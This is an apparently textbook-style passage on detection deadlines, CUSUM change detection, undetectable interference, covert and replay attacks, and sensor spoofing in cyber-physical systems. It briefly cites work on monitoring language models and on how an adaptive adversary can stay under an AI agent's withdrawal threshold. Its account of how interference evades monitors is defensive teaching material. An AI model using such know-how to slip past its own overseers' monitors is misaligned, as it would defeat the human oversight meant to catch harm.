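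Substituting w² = 3g/(2L) shows that nobody can balance a stick shorter than 3gτ²/4 with this kind of feedback. At a delay of 0.23 seconds, the limit is about 39 centimetres. The limit is proportional to the square of the delay, so a person with twice the delay needs a stick four times as long.

Kovacs and colleagues tested this by adding delay to a simulated stick-balancing task. Each of the 27 participants practised for ten minutes with a five-metre stick, then tried shorter and shorter ones. A length counted as balanced if the person kept the stick within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. The experimenters then repeated the test with extra delay, increasing it in steps of 50 milliseconds up to 300. The shortest length people could balance grew roughly with the square of the delay, and a curve of that form fitted the results well for 21 of the 27. All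 27 needed longer sticks than the theoretical minimum, as expected, because at that minimum only one exact choice of *p* and *d* works. In their model, allowing for a 10 per cent error in *p* more than doubles the minimum length.

Milton, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs*, report that seated expert balancers with a delay of 0.23 seconds kept a 32-centimetre stick upright for four minutes, though it was shorter than the formula's limit of 39 centimetres. That limit applies to one kind of controller, and the experts were evidently using another. Insperger and Milton (2017) argue that they use a predicting controller, which stores the corrections it made during the last τ seconds and uses a model of the stick to work out where the stick must be now, much as the controller in the letter game used its own last move.

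It is less clear whether ordinary balancers do this. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compared the movements of 31 people with simulations of both kinds of controller, and plain delayed feedback fitted better than prediction. Six of these people had practised for many days with a 90-centimetre stick. By the formula, plain feedback can balance a stick of that length with a delay of up to 0.35 seconds, so they may not have needed to predict.

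### What prediction cannot remove

A model of the stick can't predict a gust of wind that began a tenth of a second ago. During the delay, the effect of any unexpected push grows uncorrected by a factor of up to about e^(wτ), where τ is the delay and w is the exponential rate at which the stick's tilt grows. With a delay of 0.23 seconds, the factor is 2.4 for a one-metre stick and 4.8 for the experts' 32-centimetre stick.

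If the correction has a maximum strength *U*, this growth sets a deadline. Let *z* be the deviation plus its speed divided by *w*. The controller can bring the stick back only while *z* is below U/w², so if a push leaves it at *z*₀, the time available is

(1/w)·ln(U/(w²z₀)).

Doubling the headroom in the tank doubles the time available to respond. With the stick, because of the logarithm, doubling the strength of the correction adds only a fixed amount of time, which is 0.18 seconds for a one-metre stick. When harm leads to more harm, responding sooner therefore usually helps more than using a stronger actuator.

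Leong and Doyle show that sensor errors have a similar effect. With any linear controller of the usual kind, some pattern of sensor noise is magnified at least e^(wτ) times in the stick's position. The bound gets worse if the sensor measures the wrong point. It is nearly six times as high for a person who can see only a point a third of the way up the stick, which anyone can check with a telescopic pointer and a cap that hides the top. The stick's weight hardly matters by comparison. By their calculation, a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, apart from arm fatigue.

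Feedback shrinks slow wobbles and magnifies fast ones, or the other way round, depending on the design. *Bode's integral* makes this trade-off exact. It averages the logarithm of the magnification over all frequencies, with most weight on the slow ones. The logarithm makes halving a wobble count as much below zero as doubling it counts above. Leong and Doyle show that for sensor noise on the balanced stick this average is never below wτ, so a designer who reduces the magnification at some frequencies has to accept more at others. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. If natural noise has a known pattern, the designer can put the greatest magnification at frequencies where there is little noise, but an intruder who can feed a signal into the sensor will choose the frequency with the greatest magnification.

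### Worms and intruders

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Each infected machine infects others, so the number of infections grows exponentially at first. A defender who can tolerate twice as many infections therefore gains only one more doubling time to respond.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm modelled on Code-Red, which had spread in 2001, to find out how fast an automatic defence would have to react. The simulated internet had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected one tried ten random addresses a second. To keep infections below 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours, a defence that blocked all traffic from machines known to be infected had to react within about 20 minutes. A defence that recognised the worm's code and blocked it everywhere had about two hours.

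The 20-minute figure is the average time an infected machine took to find a vulnerable one. The internet had about 4.3 billion addresses, 360,000 of them vulnerable, and each infected machine tried ten a second. If the defence cuts each machine off sooner than that, each infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. A defence that filters the worm's code can react more slowly because it needs to react only once, whereas one that blocks addresses must react again to each newly infected machine. Both figures assume that the defence covers the whole network, which no real defence did.

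A worm that tried a thousand addresses a second would cut the 20 minutes to 12 seconds. The Slammer worm came close to that speed in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. The worm fitted into a single small packet, and early on the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. It reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Starting from one machine and doubling at that rate, it would have infected 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines in under a minute and a half. Network operators could not have agreed on a response in that time, and most automatic defences would have struggled to react.

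People who break into networks by hand are slower, but they have become much faster. The security company CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another on the same network. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. The staff in Abernathy, who caught their intruders within 30 seconds, would have been fast enough for the average intruder but slightly too slow for the fastest. A defence that has to work every time must act within 27 seconds, unless something in the network slows the intruder down.

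### Birds in front of cars

Animals also have to react in time to escape danger, and some react too late even though they see it coming and are physically able to get away. In *Speed Kills*, DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2015) showed captive brown-headed cowbirds videos of a vehicle driving straight at them, at simulated speeds from 60 to 360 kilometres an hour. They recorded when each bird became alert and when it took off.

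The birds took off at about the same distance whatever the vehicle's speed, so they had less time to escape from faster vehicles. For example, a bird that always takes off when a car is 30 metres away would have 1.8 seconds at 60 kilometres an hour, 0.9 at 120 and 0.3 at 360. Above 120 kilometres an hour, the birds generally took off too late to escape. At 180 and above, the researchers could find no pattern in the responses.

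Taking off at a fixed distance is probably a good rule against hawks and cats, whose speeds vary much less, and it spares the bird from estimating speed. The experiment used videos, so it measured the birds' timing rather than their deaths. Still, it shows that at moderately high speeds the birds could have escaped by leaving earlier, but their rule for when to respond made them wait too long.

Engineers build the same fault into alarms. Suppose the tank's controller waits until the level reaches 95 litres and then needs two seconds to open the drain. At an inflow of 2 litres a second, the level peaks at 99. At 4 litres a second it reaches 103, although the drain can handle that inflow and the water took more than 11 seconds to reach the alarm level. An alarm at 90 litres would have opened the drain in time. An alarm just above 50 would leave the most time, but every ripple on the surface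 would set it off.

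## How long it takes to be sure that something is wrong

The slow controller in the earlier calculations always detected an inflow. With a noisy sensor, detecting it can take longer than the rest of the response. Suppose the tank has no level gauge, only a flow meter on the inlet that gives one reading a second. Each reading is the true inflow plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 litres a second, so about a third of readings are off by more than 2 litres a second.

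An intruder turns on a hose, and the next reading is 3. This could mean an inflow of 4 litres a second and an error of minus 1, or no inflow and an error of 3. A faster computer wouldn't help, because one reading isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. The controller has to wait for more readings while the tank fills.

If the controller instead responded to every reading above 4 litres a second, it would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms a day, because about 2 per cent of readings exceed that level even with no inflow. To get down to one false alarm a day, it would have to ignore every reading below about 8.5 litres a second. An inflow of 4 litres a second would then take 77 seconds on average to set off the alarm, but it would fill the tank in 12.5 seconds.

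### Adding up the evidence

*Quickest change detection* is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Its best-known method is the *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The test has four steps:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. For each reading, work out how many times more likely it is with the interference than without it, and add the logarithm of that ratio to the total.
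3. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

For an inflow of 4 litres a second and this meter, the logarithm is the reading minus 2. If the readings are 3.1, 5.6, 1.4, 6.4, 3.7 and 4.9, the running total is 1.1, 4.7, 4.1, 8.5, 10.2 and 13.1. With a threshold of 11.4, the alarm sounds at the sixth reading, although none of the six would have triggered it alone.

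The third step matters because the total tends to fall by 2 a second when there is no inflow. Without the reset, a quiet hour would leave it about 7,200 below zero, and a real inflow would then need another hour to bring it back up.

The threshold is 11.4 because the owner will accept an average of one false alarm a day. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms. A day has 86,400 readings, and the natural logarithm of 86,400 is 11.4.

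### Lorden's bound

While the hose is running at 4 litres a second, the total rises by 2 per reading on average. This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how much information each reading gives about whether the interference is present. If f₁ is the probability distribution of readings with the interference and f₀ the distribution without it, the divergence is

D = average of ln(f₁/f₀) over readings drawn from f₁.

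D is measured in *nats*, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. For a shift of size *q* in readings with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation σ, D = q²/(2σ²), which is q²/8 here because σ = 2. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case, waiting longer does not help.

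Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how fast any detector could be. To rule out lucky cases, he counted the average delay from the worst possible starting moment, after the most misleading possible run of earlier readings. Among detectors with an average of at least γ readings between false alarms, the smallest achievable delay is, to first order,

(ln γ)/D readings.

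CUSUM reaches this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ if the readings are independent and the detector knows both distributions.

The formula also applies outside control engineering. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to ask how soon a monitor could notice that a language model has started making things up. From 33 measured features, it estimates about 3.5 nats for each token (a word or piece of a word). A monitor with one false alarm per hundred tokens would then need at least 1.3 tokens on average. The tank's meter gives much weaker evidence, particularly about slow inflows:

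| Inflow (litres a second) | Information per reading (nats) | Average time to alarm | Water in by then | Time until the tank is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 s | 23 litres | 12.5 s |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23 s | 45 litres | 25 s |
| 1 | 0.125 | 91 s | 91 litres | 50 s |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 364 s | 182 litres | 100 s |

Halving the inflow doubles the time until the tank is full but quadruples the time until the alarm. At an inflow of *q* litres a second, the alarm takes 11.4 × 8/q², or about 91/q², seconds, and the tank fills in 50/q seconds. The alarm comes first only if *q* is more than 91/50, or about 1.8 litres a second. The drain can't keep up with more than 5 litres a second. The controller therefore protects the tank against a steady inflow of between roughly 1.8 and 5 litres a second, and an intruder can defeat it by pouring either slower or faster than that.

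In the table, each CUSUM test is set for the inflow it faces. The test set for 4 litres a second takes about half an hour to raise the alarm when the inflow is 1 litre a second, because its total then tends to fall by 1 a second. Lorden showed that a detector can test for every size of change at once and, to first order, be as fast as if it had been set for the right size in advance. But this only brings the delay back to the 91 seconds in the table.

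An intruder can also spread harm thinly over many events. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a long series of tasks, any of which may end in a harmful event. A running test withdraws the agent when such events become too frequent. The paper proves an upper limit on how many harmful events beyond the tolerated rate can occur before the agent is withdrawn. This limit is proportional to the square root of the planned number of tasks, so it doubles when the number of tasks quadruples. An attacker may not be able to reach it.

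### Where the approximation is weak

Lorden's formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. Exact figures for CUSUM require solving intractable integral equations, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) points out. For bell-shaped noise, a better approximation is (ln(γD) − 1)/D. At an inflow of 4 litres a second, it hardly changes the estimated average time to an alarm. At 1 litre a second, it lowers the estimate from 91 seconds to 66, but the tank still floods 16 seconds before that. The smallest inflow the controller can handle drops from 1.8 to about 1.4 litres a second.

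All these delays are averages. By the better approximation, the alarm for an inflow of 2 litres a second takes 19 seconds on average, less than the 25 available, but about one time in five it comes too late. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) therefore replace the average with *latency*, a delay that the detector exceeds only with some small chosen probability. They also want a low probability of any false alarm during the period of operation. CUSUM with a fixed threshold can't achieve this over an unlimited period, because it is certain to give a false alarm eventually. Their version raises the threshold in proportion to the logarithm of the time elapsed, so it gradually becomes slower to respond.

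### Between two readings

The calculations so far also assume that the inflow is steady. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a typical detector for a control loop, which compares its evidence with a threshold once per sampling period. If the tank's meter measures only the flow at the instant of each reading, somebody could tip in 60 litres during the half-second after one reading without affecting the next.

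The intruder can fill the tank in short bursts. Suppose the hose runs at 4 litres a second for half of every second, always between readings. The tank gains 2 litres a second and is full in 25 seconds, while the meter shows only noise.

This is an extreme case of *aliasing*, in which regular sampling makes a fast change look like a slow one. Aliasing is why wagon wheels in old films sometimes seem to turn backwards. If the inflow rises and falls smoothly 11 times in ten seconds, a meter that reads it once a second gives the same readings as it would if the inflow rose and fell once in ten seconds. A controller that responds to those readings will try to correct a slow swing that isn't there. Regular sampling can identify a frequency reliably only if the engineer knows that it is below half the sampling rate.

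A meter that counts all the litres since the last reading would detect the pulsed hose. So would readings taken at random moments, since the hose would be running for about half of them. Engineers often put a smoothing filter in front of the sampler to remove fast changes, although this adds delay. None of these measures would protect the tank if 60 litres arrived in half a second.

Averaging over many readings can hide brief interference too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a false reading of an aircraft's pitch that lasted 0.3 seconds, or 15 control steps. Their detector compared the average error over a window of recent steps with a threshold. Longer windows gave fewer false alarms but averaged the attack with more normal readings. With a window of 40 steps, the detector missed the attack completely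 in 3 of 100 runs, and it missed more attacks with longer windows.

### What a false alarm costs

A controller can't safely respond to every suspicious reading, because responding to a false alarm can do as much harm as the interference. If the tank's drain opens fully by mistake, the tank loses all 50 litres in ten seconds. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind. An intruder who can make the readings noisier may be able to trigger such responses on purpose.

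Frequent false alarms also make the real ones harder to believe. If the tank has one false alarm a day and one real intrusion a year, 365 of every 366 alarms are false. Staff who have to check each one may well start ignoring them.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so reducing them from one a day to one a year makes it only about 50 per cent longer. By Lorden's formula, this raises the slowest inflow the controller can handle from 1.8 to 2.8 litres a second. Accepting one false alarm an hour instead lowers it to 1.3 litres a second.

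Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, instead fixes the delay and asks how rare false alarms can then be. To notice an inflow of 1 litre a second within 50 seconds on average, the tank's controller would have to accept a false alarm about every three hours, by the better approximation. An average of 50 seconds leaves no margin, and many alarms would still come late. For an average of 35 seconds, the controller would have to accept a false alarm about every half hour. Half-hourly false alarms would be ruinous if each one emptied the tank, but might be acceptable if each one only closed an inlet valve for a minute.

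### Detection with a deadline

An accurate alarm can be useless if it comes too late. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) simulates three attacks on a chemical plant. In one, the alarm sounds almost at the moment of overflow. In the other two, the detector gives no alarm before the damage. *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (2025) counts a detection as successful only if it comes before the system reaches a critical state.

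Since the deadline depends on how close the system is to harm, the alarm's sensitivity can vary too. Zhang and colleagues' detector repeatedly calculates how soon the system could become unsafe, given everything its actuators and a bounded disturbance could do. It uses a long window when there is plenty of time and a short one when there isn't. In 100 simulated flights with a false pitch reading, a detector with a fixed window missed the deadline 96 times and the adaptive one never did. The trade-off was more false alarms, whose rate exceeded 10 per cent in 73 of the flights, compared with 42 for the fixed window. The adaptive detector also failed in some settings, missing the deadline in 76 of 100 runs when the attack delayed a turning vehicle's readings.

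The alarm must also leave time for recovery. In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues adjust the alarm threshold so that a safe recovery remains possible for at least three more control steps. They tested this on simulated lane keeping, aircraft pitch and a line of four vehicles, with three kinds of attack on each. A CUSUM detector failed to keep the three-step margin in between 37 and 77 of every 100 runs, while their detector kept it in every run. In the line of vehicles, their detector also raised fewer false alarms than the others tested, because it became less sensitive when there was more than enough time to recover.

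This advantage shrinks as the noise grows. Xu and colleagues' detector had no false alarms when there was little noise and the target range for the gap between vehicles was wide. With four times the noise and half the range, its false-alarm rate was 53 per cent. The guarantee still held, but false alarms kept the system in recovery for much of the time.

### More sensors and better models

Better equipment eases the trade-off, and Lorden's formula shows by how much. Information from independent sensors adds up, so four flow meters give four times as much as one and cut the delay to a quarter. The slowest inflow that the controller can handle falls from 1.8 to 0.45 litres a second. A single meter with half the noise has the same effect.

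A better model helps if some of the noise is predictable, such as a ripple from a pump that runs at a known speed. If the model accounts for half of the noise's variance, the limit halves to 0.9 litres a second. Reading the meter ten times a second would lower the limit to about 0.2, but only if the errors in successive readings are independent, which they often aren't when the readings are close together. Similarly, if half of the variance comes from vibration that affects every meter equally, adding meters can't bring the limit below 0.9.

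The biggest improvement comes from measuring the water level instead of the rate of flow. Suppose the tank gets its level gauge back, with an error of 2 litres in each reading, and the level is normally steady. An inflow of 1 litre a second raises the level by a litre every second, so each reading is stronger evidence than the last. By the same calculation as before, the controller detects this inflow after about 6 seconds and 6 litres. It detects an inflow of 0.1 litres a second after about half a minute and 3 litres. Slow pouring no longer evades detection, because the gauge measures the accumulated water, which is what does the harm.

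The gauge's advantage depends on knowing what the level should be. In a town's water tower, the level rises and falls all day as people use water, and the controller has to distinguish an intruder's effect on the level from theirs. The gauge's zero point can also drift. If it can drift by the equivalent of a litre an hour, the controller can't distinguish that from a leak into the tank of a litre an hour, which would fill the tank in just over two days.

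## Interference that the sensors cannot register

A slowly drifting gauge hides only slow leaks, but some interference can go undetected at any speed. Suppose the tank's level gauge is stuck at 50 litres and an intruder turns on a hose. The controller receives a reading of 50 every second, just as it would on a night with no intruder, so whatever its strategy, it does the same thing in both cases. Keeping the drain closed lets the hose flood the tank, while opening it empties the tank on every night without an intruder.

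Interference is *undetectable* if it produces readings that could also have arisen without it. Whatever strategy the system uses, it can't tell from those readings whether interference is present. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the system would still choose each action with the same probability in both cases. It can be sure of surviving only if some course of action is safe both with and without the interference.

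### How readings miss interference

In the simplest case, no sensor measures the affected quantity. The tank's gauge measures only how much water there is, so a spoonful of dye could spoil all 50 litres without visibly changing the reading.

The quantity being measured can also go outside the sensor's working range. If the gauge's scale ends at 90 litres, it gives the same reading at 90 as at 99. Similarly, the flow meter that read the inflow once a second missed whatever an intruder added between readings.

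Sometimes the interference controls the sensor itself. An intruder can choose the readings by holding down the gauge's float or changing the gauge's signal on its way to the controller.

Some harm leaves the system unchanged. Someone who copies the tank's records may learn when the owner is on holiday, but the water, the gauge and the drain work as before, so a sensor that measures only the system won't register the copying. Strictly speaking, this isn't interference, but the owner may still count it as harm.

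### When readings determine the state

Control theorists describe many such systems with a linear model:

x′ = Ax + Bu + Fd

y = Cx + Gd

Here *x* lists the quantities in the state, such as water levels, and *x′* is how fast each one changes. The controller's commands are *u*, the interference is *d* and the readings are *y*. The capital letters are matrices (tables of fixed numbers). *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* describes how the commands affect it, and *C* describes which quantities the sensors measure.

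An intruder with a hose acts through *F*, and one who falsifies a gauge acts through *G*. If *F* and *G* are both zero, *d* drops out of the equations. This happens when an intruder only copies records. The model doesn't cover a gauge that has reached the end of its scale, because it treats *C* as constant.

A system is *observable* if readings taken over some time, without interference, determine the state it started in. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) defines the observability matrix of a system with *n* quantities as the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked. C gives the readings, CA gives how fast they change when the system is left alone, and CA² gives how fast that rate changes. The system is observable if every nonzero state gives a nonzero result when multiplied by at least one of these matrices.

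Suppose a wall divides the tank into two chambers. Each chamber holds up to 50 litres and starts with 25, and the only gauge is in the left one. If the wall is solid, the right chamber is unobservable. A hose filling that chamber at 4 litres a second makes it overflow in just over six seconds, while the gauge still reads 25 litres.

Suppose the wall has a small hole low down, and the flow through it each second is a tenth of the difference in volume between the two chambers. The system is now observable with the same single gauge. If the left chamber gains half a litre a second, the right chamber must contain 5 litres more than the left.

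### Interference that cancels out at the sensors

An observable system can still suffer undetectable interference, because observability concerns readings taken without any. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out exactly when this can happen. They call interference undetectable if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

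y(x₁, d, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side gives the sensor readings when the system starts at x₁ and somebody interferes, and the right side gives the readings when it starts at x₂ and nobody interferes.

In a linear system effects simply add up, so one situation can be subtracted from the other. This leaves a movement of the state which, together with the interference, keeps every reading at zero:

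x′ = Ax + Fd and 0 = Cx + Gd.

Engineers call such movements the *zero dynamics* of the system. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that interference is undetectable exactly when it sets off only zero dynamics. Such interference may move a lot of water or current, but its effects cancel out at every sensor.

To find these movements, an engineer looks for a number *s*, a state *x* other than zero and a pattern of interference *g* such that

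sx = Ax + Fg and 0 = Cx + Gg.

Interference that follows the pattern *g* and varies over time as e^(st) then moves the state by x·e^(st) without changing any reading. If *s* is negative, the hidden movement dies away. If *s* is positive, it grows until something breaks. (When *s* is a complex number, its real part decides.)

In the divided tank, whether interference can stay hidden depends on where the intruder can add water. If the intruder can only pour water into the right chamber, any extra water pushes more through the hole and raises the left level, so the controller can detect it. If the gauge is noisy, the controller still needs time to be sure.

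Suppose instead that a thief can draw water only from the left chamber, and that the right chamber starts with 35 litres but the controller has no data on this. Water flows through the hole into the left chamber, at first at one litre a second, and the thief removes it as fast as it arrives. The gauge stays at 25, as it would if both chambers had started with 25 litres and there were no thief. The right chamber's 10-litre surplus shrinks by a tenth each second (*s* = −0.1), so the thief can take at most 10 litres this way. A controller that had the right chamber's starting level would detect the theft, because the left level would not rise as predicted.

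An intruder who can reach both chambers does much better. The hose pours 4 litres a second into the right chamber while a siphon removes from the left whatever comes through the hole. The gauge stays at 25, and the right chamber overflows after just under ten seconds. Knowing the starting state doesn't help here, because the interference has no effect on the readings even when there is no unknown surplus to mask it. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) shows that this is the only kind of interference that remains undetectable when the detector knows the starting state completely.

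### Counting the routes to the sensors

Pasqualetti and colleagues also give a test that needs only a map of which parts affect which. It compares the number of points where interference can enter with the number of routes from those points to the sensors, counting only routes that share no part. If the starting state is known and there are fewer routes than entry points, undetectable interference exists. If there are enough routes, it doesn't, except for unlucky combinations of numbers. The divided tank fails the test because it has two entry points and only one gauge, but a second gauge in the right chamber would fix this.

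Two sensors don't always provide two separate routes for detecting interference. In a simulated power network with three generators, Pasqualetti and colleagues put both sensors on the first generator, one for its angle and one for its speed, and let interference in at two points elsewhere. Every route to the sensors passed through the same bottleneck, and the interference drove the second and third generators out of control while the first ran normally. Moving one sensor to another part of the network created two separate routes. Interference could then go undetected only if the network's starting state was unknown, and by their figures its hidden effects would die away.

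In a model water network with 96 junctions, a thief can steal from a reservoir undetected even though the network has seven pressure sensors. The thief takes water, adjusts a pump so that pressures elsewhere stay normal, and falsifies the one sensor at the reservoir. If there were a flow meter between the reservoir and the pump, the thief would have to falsify that as well.

A monitor can detect more false readings if it checks how readings change over time as well as whether the readings at each moment are consistent. In a standard test network with 14 connection points, four false readings are enough to evade a monitor that checks each moment separately. A monitor that also uses the network's dynamics detects any set of false readings, provided that one particular reading, a generator's angle, is genuine. The monitor can work out the state of the whole network from that reading alone, so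 the operator can concentrate on protecting one sensor.

These results assume a linear model and an attacker who knows the whole system and its state at all times. They therefore allow for a worst-case attacker, but not for noise. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that noise helps an attacker hide, because false signals can imitate noise. Researchers are still extending the theory. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), for example, applies it to attackers who can reach only some of the inputs and sensors.

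### Knowing that a gauge is false and knowing which one

Suppose the tank has no dividing wall and two gauges, which read 50 and 80 litres. At least one must be wrong, but the controller can't determine which. If a third gauge also reads 50 and at most one gauge is wrong, it must be the one that reads 80. If two gauges may be wrong, both could read 50 while the true level is 80.

A controller can detect that something is wrong as long as at least one gauge is still accurate, because false readings will conflict with that gauge's reading. It can identify which gauges are false only if most of them are accurate.

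| Gauges on the tank | False gauges it can always detect | False gauges it can always identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended this to linear systems whose sensors measure different things. The attacker controls a fixed set of up to *q* sensors and can make them read anything. Fawzi et al. prove that the controller can recover the true state if and only if any two different states would give different uncorrupted readings on more than 2*q* sensors over the observation period.

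To see why, take two states that give different readings on only 2*q* sensors. If the system is in the first state, the attacker can make *q* of those sensors read as they would in the second. If it is in the second state, the attacker can make the other *q* read as they would in the first. The readings are identical in both cases, so no method can tell them apart. With four gauges, for example, readings of 50, 50, 80 and 80 could come from a level of 50 with two gauges reading too high, or a level of 80 with two reading too low.

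The controller can therefore never be sure of the state if half or more of its sensors may be false. Fawzi and colleagues show that if fewer than half are false, the controller can recover the state in almost all linear systems, meaning that it could certainly do so in a system with randomly chosen numbers. Real systems are not random, though, and some tolerate fewer false sensors. Suppose the divided tank has a solid wall, with four gauges on the left and one on the right. If the gauge on the right is false, the controller cannot determine the state of that chamber, even though the other four gauges are correct.

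Finding out how many false sensors a particular system can tolerate is hard. The obvious method may have to check every subset of the sensors, about a million for 20 sensors. Fawzi and colleagues think a much faster method is unlikely.

Recovering the state is hard too. The best method is to find the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings, but no fast way to do this is known for the general case. Fawzi and colleagues use an easier calculation that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of false sensors, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors. In 2026, Ballotta and colleagues described the same compromise as usual for problems of this type.

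### Acting without knowing the state

A controller can sometimes act safely without knowing which gauge is wrong. If overflow is the only harm and at most one of two gauges is wrong, the controller can use the higher reading, because the true level is never above it. However, an intruder can then make it drain the tank unnecessarily. If the tank must not run dry either, there may be no action that is safe at both levels when the gauges read 50 and 80.

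*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes how much uncertainty about the starting state remains when up to *q* sensors may give false readings. If the system stays observable after losing any 2*q* sensors, only the true starting state fits the readings. If it stays observable only after losing any *q*, a finite number of states may fit, like the 50 and 80 litres here. Otherwise, infinitely many states may fit.

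*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports two methods that, "under proper conditions", recover the exact state even when more than half of the sensors are false. The limit still holds because it concerns a guarantee against every possible attack, and a well-coordinated attacker can make a majority of false sensors agree on a false state. The paper argues only that attackers would find its methods very hard to defeat.

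### Replay and covert attacks

An attacker who controls the tank's only gauge can use a *replay attack*. The attacker records the gauge's readings on a normal day and plays them back while doing something else to the system. This requires hardly any knowledge of how the tank works. But if the controller opens the drain, the recorded level doesn't fall, which exposes the attack.

In a *covert attack*, the attacker subtracts the effect of the interference from the genuine readings. If the hose has added 20 litres, the false reading is 20 litres below the true one. When the controller opens the drain, the true level and the false reading fall together. Pasqualetti and colleagues treat both kinds of attack as special cases of their model, in which interference enters through *F* and false readings through *G*.

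A covert attacker needs a good model of the system and access to both the process and the readings. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) therefore proposes a coding scheme to make such attacks harder. Under certain conditions, it prevents them even if the attacker knows its parameters. Such a code can't help if the signal was already false when the sensor encoded it.

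### Signals that fool real sensors

An attacker may be able to falsify a reading without touching the sensor or its cable. A sensor should respond to one physical quantity, but its materials and circuits also respond to others. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of published attacks, divides these unwanted responses into two groups.

A sensor can be disturbed by the kind of signal it is built to measure if that signal is too strong or at the wrong frequency. A bright light can push an optical sensor to the top of its scale, and microphones can pick up ultrasound that people can't hear. A sensor can also respond to a different kind of signal. Researchers have used laser light to send spoken commands to microphones, sound to disturb motion sensors, and electromagnetic signals to produce false touches on a touchscreen.

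Manufacturers mostly test how accurately a sensor measures its intended quantity, so they tend to miss these responses, and datasheets don't list them. Xiao and colleagues consider it impractical to eliminate all of them through design. Many of the demonstrated attacks work only at short range or with bulky laboratory equipment, but some have worked from more than ten metres away.

*SenTrojan* (2026) examines a different danger, in which someone alters a sensor's circuits to make it vulnerable to outside signals it used to resist. Tests on an unaltered sensor of the same model would not reveal this weakness.

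A false reading doesn't always cause harm. According to Xiao and colleagues, feedback in flight controllers makes them immune to most rapid oscillations in a disturbed gyroscope's readings. But a gyroscope measures how fast an aircraft is turning, and the controller adds up these rates to find which way the aircraft is pointing, so a small error that is always in the same direction builds up. Feedback can also turn a false reading into real movement, as when a stabiliser corrects a tilt that isn't there and starts to shake.

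An attacker can also do harm by withholding readings. In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), researchers changed a drone's sensor settings so that its controller no longer received usable fresh data. The software's estimates of position and movement stalled, and the control calculations stopped. The drone crashed or strayed more than 30 metres from its course, and advanced anomaly detectors missed the attack. A monitor that checks for new readings at fixed times can detect the gap, but only if it keeps running when the controller stops.

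### More sensors and different sensors

Extra sensors can make up for false ones, up to the half-of-sensors limit, but only if the attacker can't reach most of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues count a sensor as false if the attacker has changed either the sensor or the link that carries its readings. If five gauges share a cable and an attacker controls it, all five therefore count as false. Xiao and colleagues similarly find duplicate sensors ineffective against electrical interference that travels along the wiring, because it can reach all of them.

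Software has the same problem. Drasar (2022), in *Perception of the Environment*, considers a defensive program of the kind Kott proposes, running on a computer that an intruder has entered. The program can use many tools to list what is running, but they all get this information from the operating system. If the intruder has altered the part of the operating system that supplies it, every tool will leave the intruder off the list. The program may then have only indirect evidence of the intruder. The intruder might also alter the defensive program itself, but doesn't need to do so to stay off the list.

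Using different types of sensors makes it harder to falsify all their readings at once, because a signal that disturbs one type often has no effect on another. Even different models of motion sensor usually respond to different frequencies of sound. An engineer could combine the tank's float with a scale under the tank, since an intruder who holds down the float doesn't change the weight. This protection works only if no single signal affects both sensors and their readings reach the controller separately.

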